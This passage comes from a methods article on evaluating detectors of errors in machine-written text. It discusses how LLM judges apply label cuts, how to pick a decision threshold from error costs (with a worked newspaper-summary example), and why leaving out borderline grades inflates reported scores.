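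A judge asked a yes-or-no question still applies a cut, which depends on the prompt and the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models whether 600 answers to very hard questions matched the reference answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the prompt hardly affected this. But 81% of their errors were wrong passes with the shortest prompt, compared with 52% with the longest. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors, which would be about 17 wrong passes and 4 wrong failures with the shortest prompt, and 11 wrong passes and 10 wrong failures with the longest.

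The high accuracy is somewhat overstated, because the labels for 553 of the 600 answers came from a consensus of the judges themselves. On the other 47, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time. *HotelQuEST* (2026) compared a model's grades with people's on 246 answers from search systems, and most disagreements were also about borderline or partly correct answers. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide large differences in how judges treat the texts whose labels depend on the cut.

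### Placing the cut

The choice of cut should start with a decision that someone will make using the labels. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting from the use and its risks when choosing a decision threshold, and the same advice suits the label cut. For example, "Should an editor check this summary before we publish it?" is specific enough to settle most cases, while "Is this summary good?" is too vague.

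The next step is to find the least serious error that should trigger the decision, assuming the text's grade is known for certain. For example, suppose a local newspaper publishes machine-written summaries of council meetings, and an editor's check costs £3 and fixes any error. A missed minor slip costs the paper £1 on average, and a missed serious error costs £30 in corrections and complaints. Checking is worthwhile for a serious error but not for a minor slip, so the cut falls between them. If the paper printed the votes as an official record, and a minor slip such as a wrong figure cost £10, the stricter cut, which counts minor slips as errors, would be right.

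Researchers who build a general benchmark don't know how much each kind of labelling error matters to every user. They can still name one intended use, choose the main cut to suit it, and list the other cuts that a reasonable user might want.

Researchers should choose the cut before seeing any detector's scores. A five-point scale has four possible cuts, and a researcher who tries them all has four chances to find a significant difference between two equally good detectors. The risk of a false finding could rise from 5% to as much as 20%, though it will usually be lower because the four comparisons use mostly the same texts.

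The published data should include each annotator's raw grade, as well as the cut and the aggregation rule. Anyone can then recompute the labels. The results should give the share acceptable and the detectors' scores at every plausible cut. For detectors A and B from the earlier example, with 100 texts at each grade, such a report would look like this:

| Cut | Share acceptable | ROC AUC, A | ROC AUC, B | A minus B (95% interval) |
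|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 33% | 0.77 | 0.845 | −0.075 (−0.14 to −0.01) |
| Lenient | 67% | 0.92 | 0.77 | +0.15 (+0.08 to +0.22) |

The intervals assume that the two detectors' sampling errors are independent. To account for both detectors scoring the same texts, researchers can repeatedly resample those texts and recompute the difference each time. If several summaries come from one article, researchers should resample whole articles, because those summaries aren't independent.

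### From costs to a decision threshold

Once the cut is in place, the costs also determine when to flag a text. Let $p$ be the probability that a text is unacceptable, given its detector score. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, each measured relative to making the right decision. Flagging the text has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Flagging is cheaper when

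$$(1-p)\,C_F < p\,C_M, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

A false alarm costs the newspaper £3 for the check. A miss costs it £27, the difference between the £30 cost of an uncaught error and the £3 check that would have caught it. The editor should therefore check any summary with more than a 10% chance of a serious error (£3/£30). This calculation leaves out the £1 that a check saves when it fixes a minor slip.

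The rule needs a probability, and a detector score of 0.10 may not mean a 10% chance of error. The newspaper can find out what the scores mean by grading a sample. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 summaries:

| Detector score | Summaries | Unacceptable | Share unacceptable | Total cost of checking this band and all higher ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 40 | 32 | 80% | £2,460 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80 | 32 | 40% | £1,740 |
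| 0.4 to 0.6 | 130 | 26 | 20% | £1,350 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 250 | 15 | 6% | £1,650 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 5 | 1% | £3,000 |

The share of summaries that are unacceptable passes 10% at a score of 0.4, so the decision threshold is 0.4. At this threshold, the editor checks 250 summaries for £750 and misses 20 serious errors, which cost another £600, for a total of £1,350. Flagging only the summaries that are more likely than not to be unacceptable would cost £2,460, or 82% more. The costs don't have to be exact, because 0.4 remains the best threshold in the table as long as a serious error costs between £15 and £50.

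The sample is just large enough for this decision. The 95% interval for the share of unacceptable summaries is about 4% to 10% in the band below the threshold and 14% to 28% in the band above it. The £1,350 probably slightly underestimates the future cost, because the newspaper chose the threshold to suit these summaries. The newspaper should estimate the cost again on a separate set, as Sarmah and colleagues also advise.

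Several benchmarks tune the threshold for balanced accuracy, which amounts to using the same rule with unstated costs. Balanced accuracy is highest when the detector flags every text for which $p > u$, where $u$ is the share of texts that are unacceptable. In the sample $u$ is 11%, so tuning would happen to give the newspaper the right threshold. But if a serious error cost only £6, the rule would require a 50% chance of error, and checking only the top band would be cheapest. Tuning for balanced accuracy would still put the threshold at 0.4.

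The threshold may also need to change when the generator does. Suppose a worse generator raises the share of unacceptable summaries from 11% to 30%, while the distribution of detector scores within each class stays the same. The chance that a summary scoring between 0.2 and 0.4 contains a serious error would rise from 6% to about 18%, and the editor should start checking those summaries too.

When nobody can quantify how bad an error is, Sarmah and colleagues suggest asking stakeholders what error rates they would accept. These rates are easy to misread, because the unacceptable share of a filter's output also depends on how many of the original texts were unacceptable. If a filter passes 5% of unacceptable texts and 60% of acceptable ones, 2% of its output is unacceptable when a fifth of the original texts were, and 11% when three fifths were.

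A user with probabilities for each grade can do slightly better than the binary rule. Let $p_g$ be the probability that the text has grade $g$, $L_g$ the cost of letting such a text through, and $K$ the cost of a check that fixes any error. Checking is worthwhile when

$$\sum_g p_g\,L_g > K$$

A summary with a 9% chance of a serious error and a 60% chance of a minor slip has an expected cost of £2.70 + £0.60 = £3.30. The newspaper should check it, but would not do so under the binary rule. This mistake costs only 30p, but the loss would be larger if errors within one class differed greatly in cost. Estimating these probabilities requires the raw grades.

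### Leaving out the middle grades

Some researchers avoid choosing a cut by removing the texts near it. This makes the task look easier, as it did for FaithJudge. The three-level detector described earlier had a ROC AUC of 0.84 at either cut when the grades were equally common. Without the minor errors it would score 0.92, because only the easiest comparison, between the highest and lowest grades, would remain. Removing these texts can also hide a reason to prefer one detector to another. Detector A would lead detector B by 0.94 to 0.89, and the results would not show B's advantage on minor errors.

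Removing texts on which annotators disagree has a similar effect. In *SLR-Eval*, the majority verdict of the nine judgements matched one human reviewer on 92.4% of 852 criteria and the other on 89.7%. On the 763 criteria where the reviewers agreed with each other, it matched them 95.8% of the time. The increase comes from leaving out the other 89 criteria, not from better judgements. On each of those, a yes-or-no verdict has to match one reviewer and contradict the other, so the average match can only be 50%.

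A paper that reports results without the middle grades should also report the results on all the texts, how many texts were removed, and what share of those the detector flagged. In the newspaper example, only the results on all the texts predict the cost.
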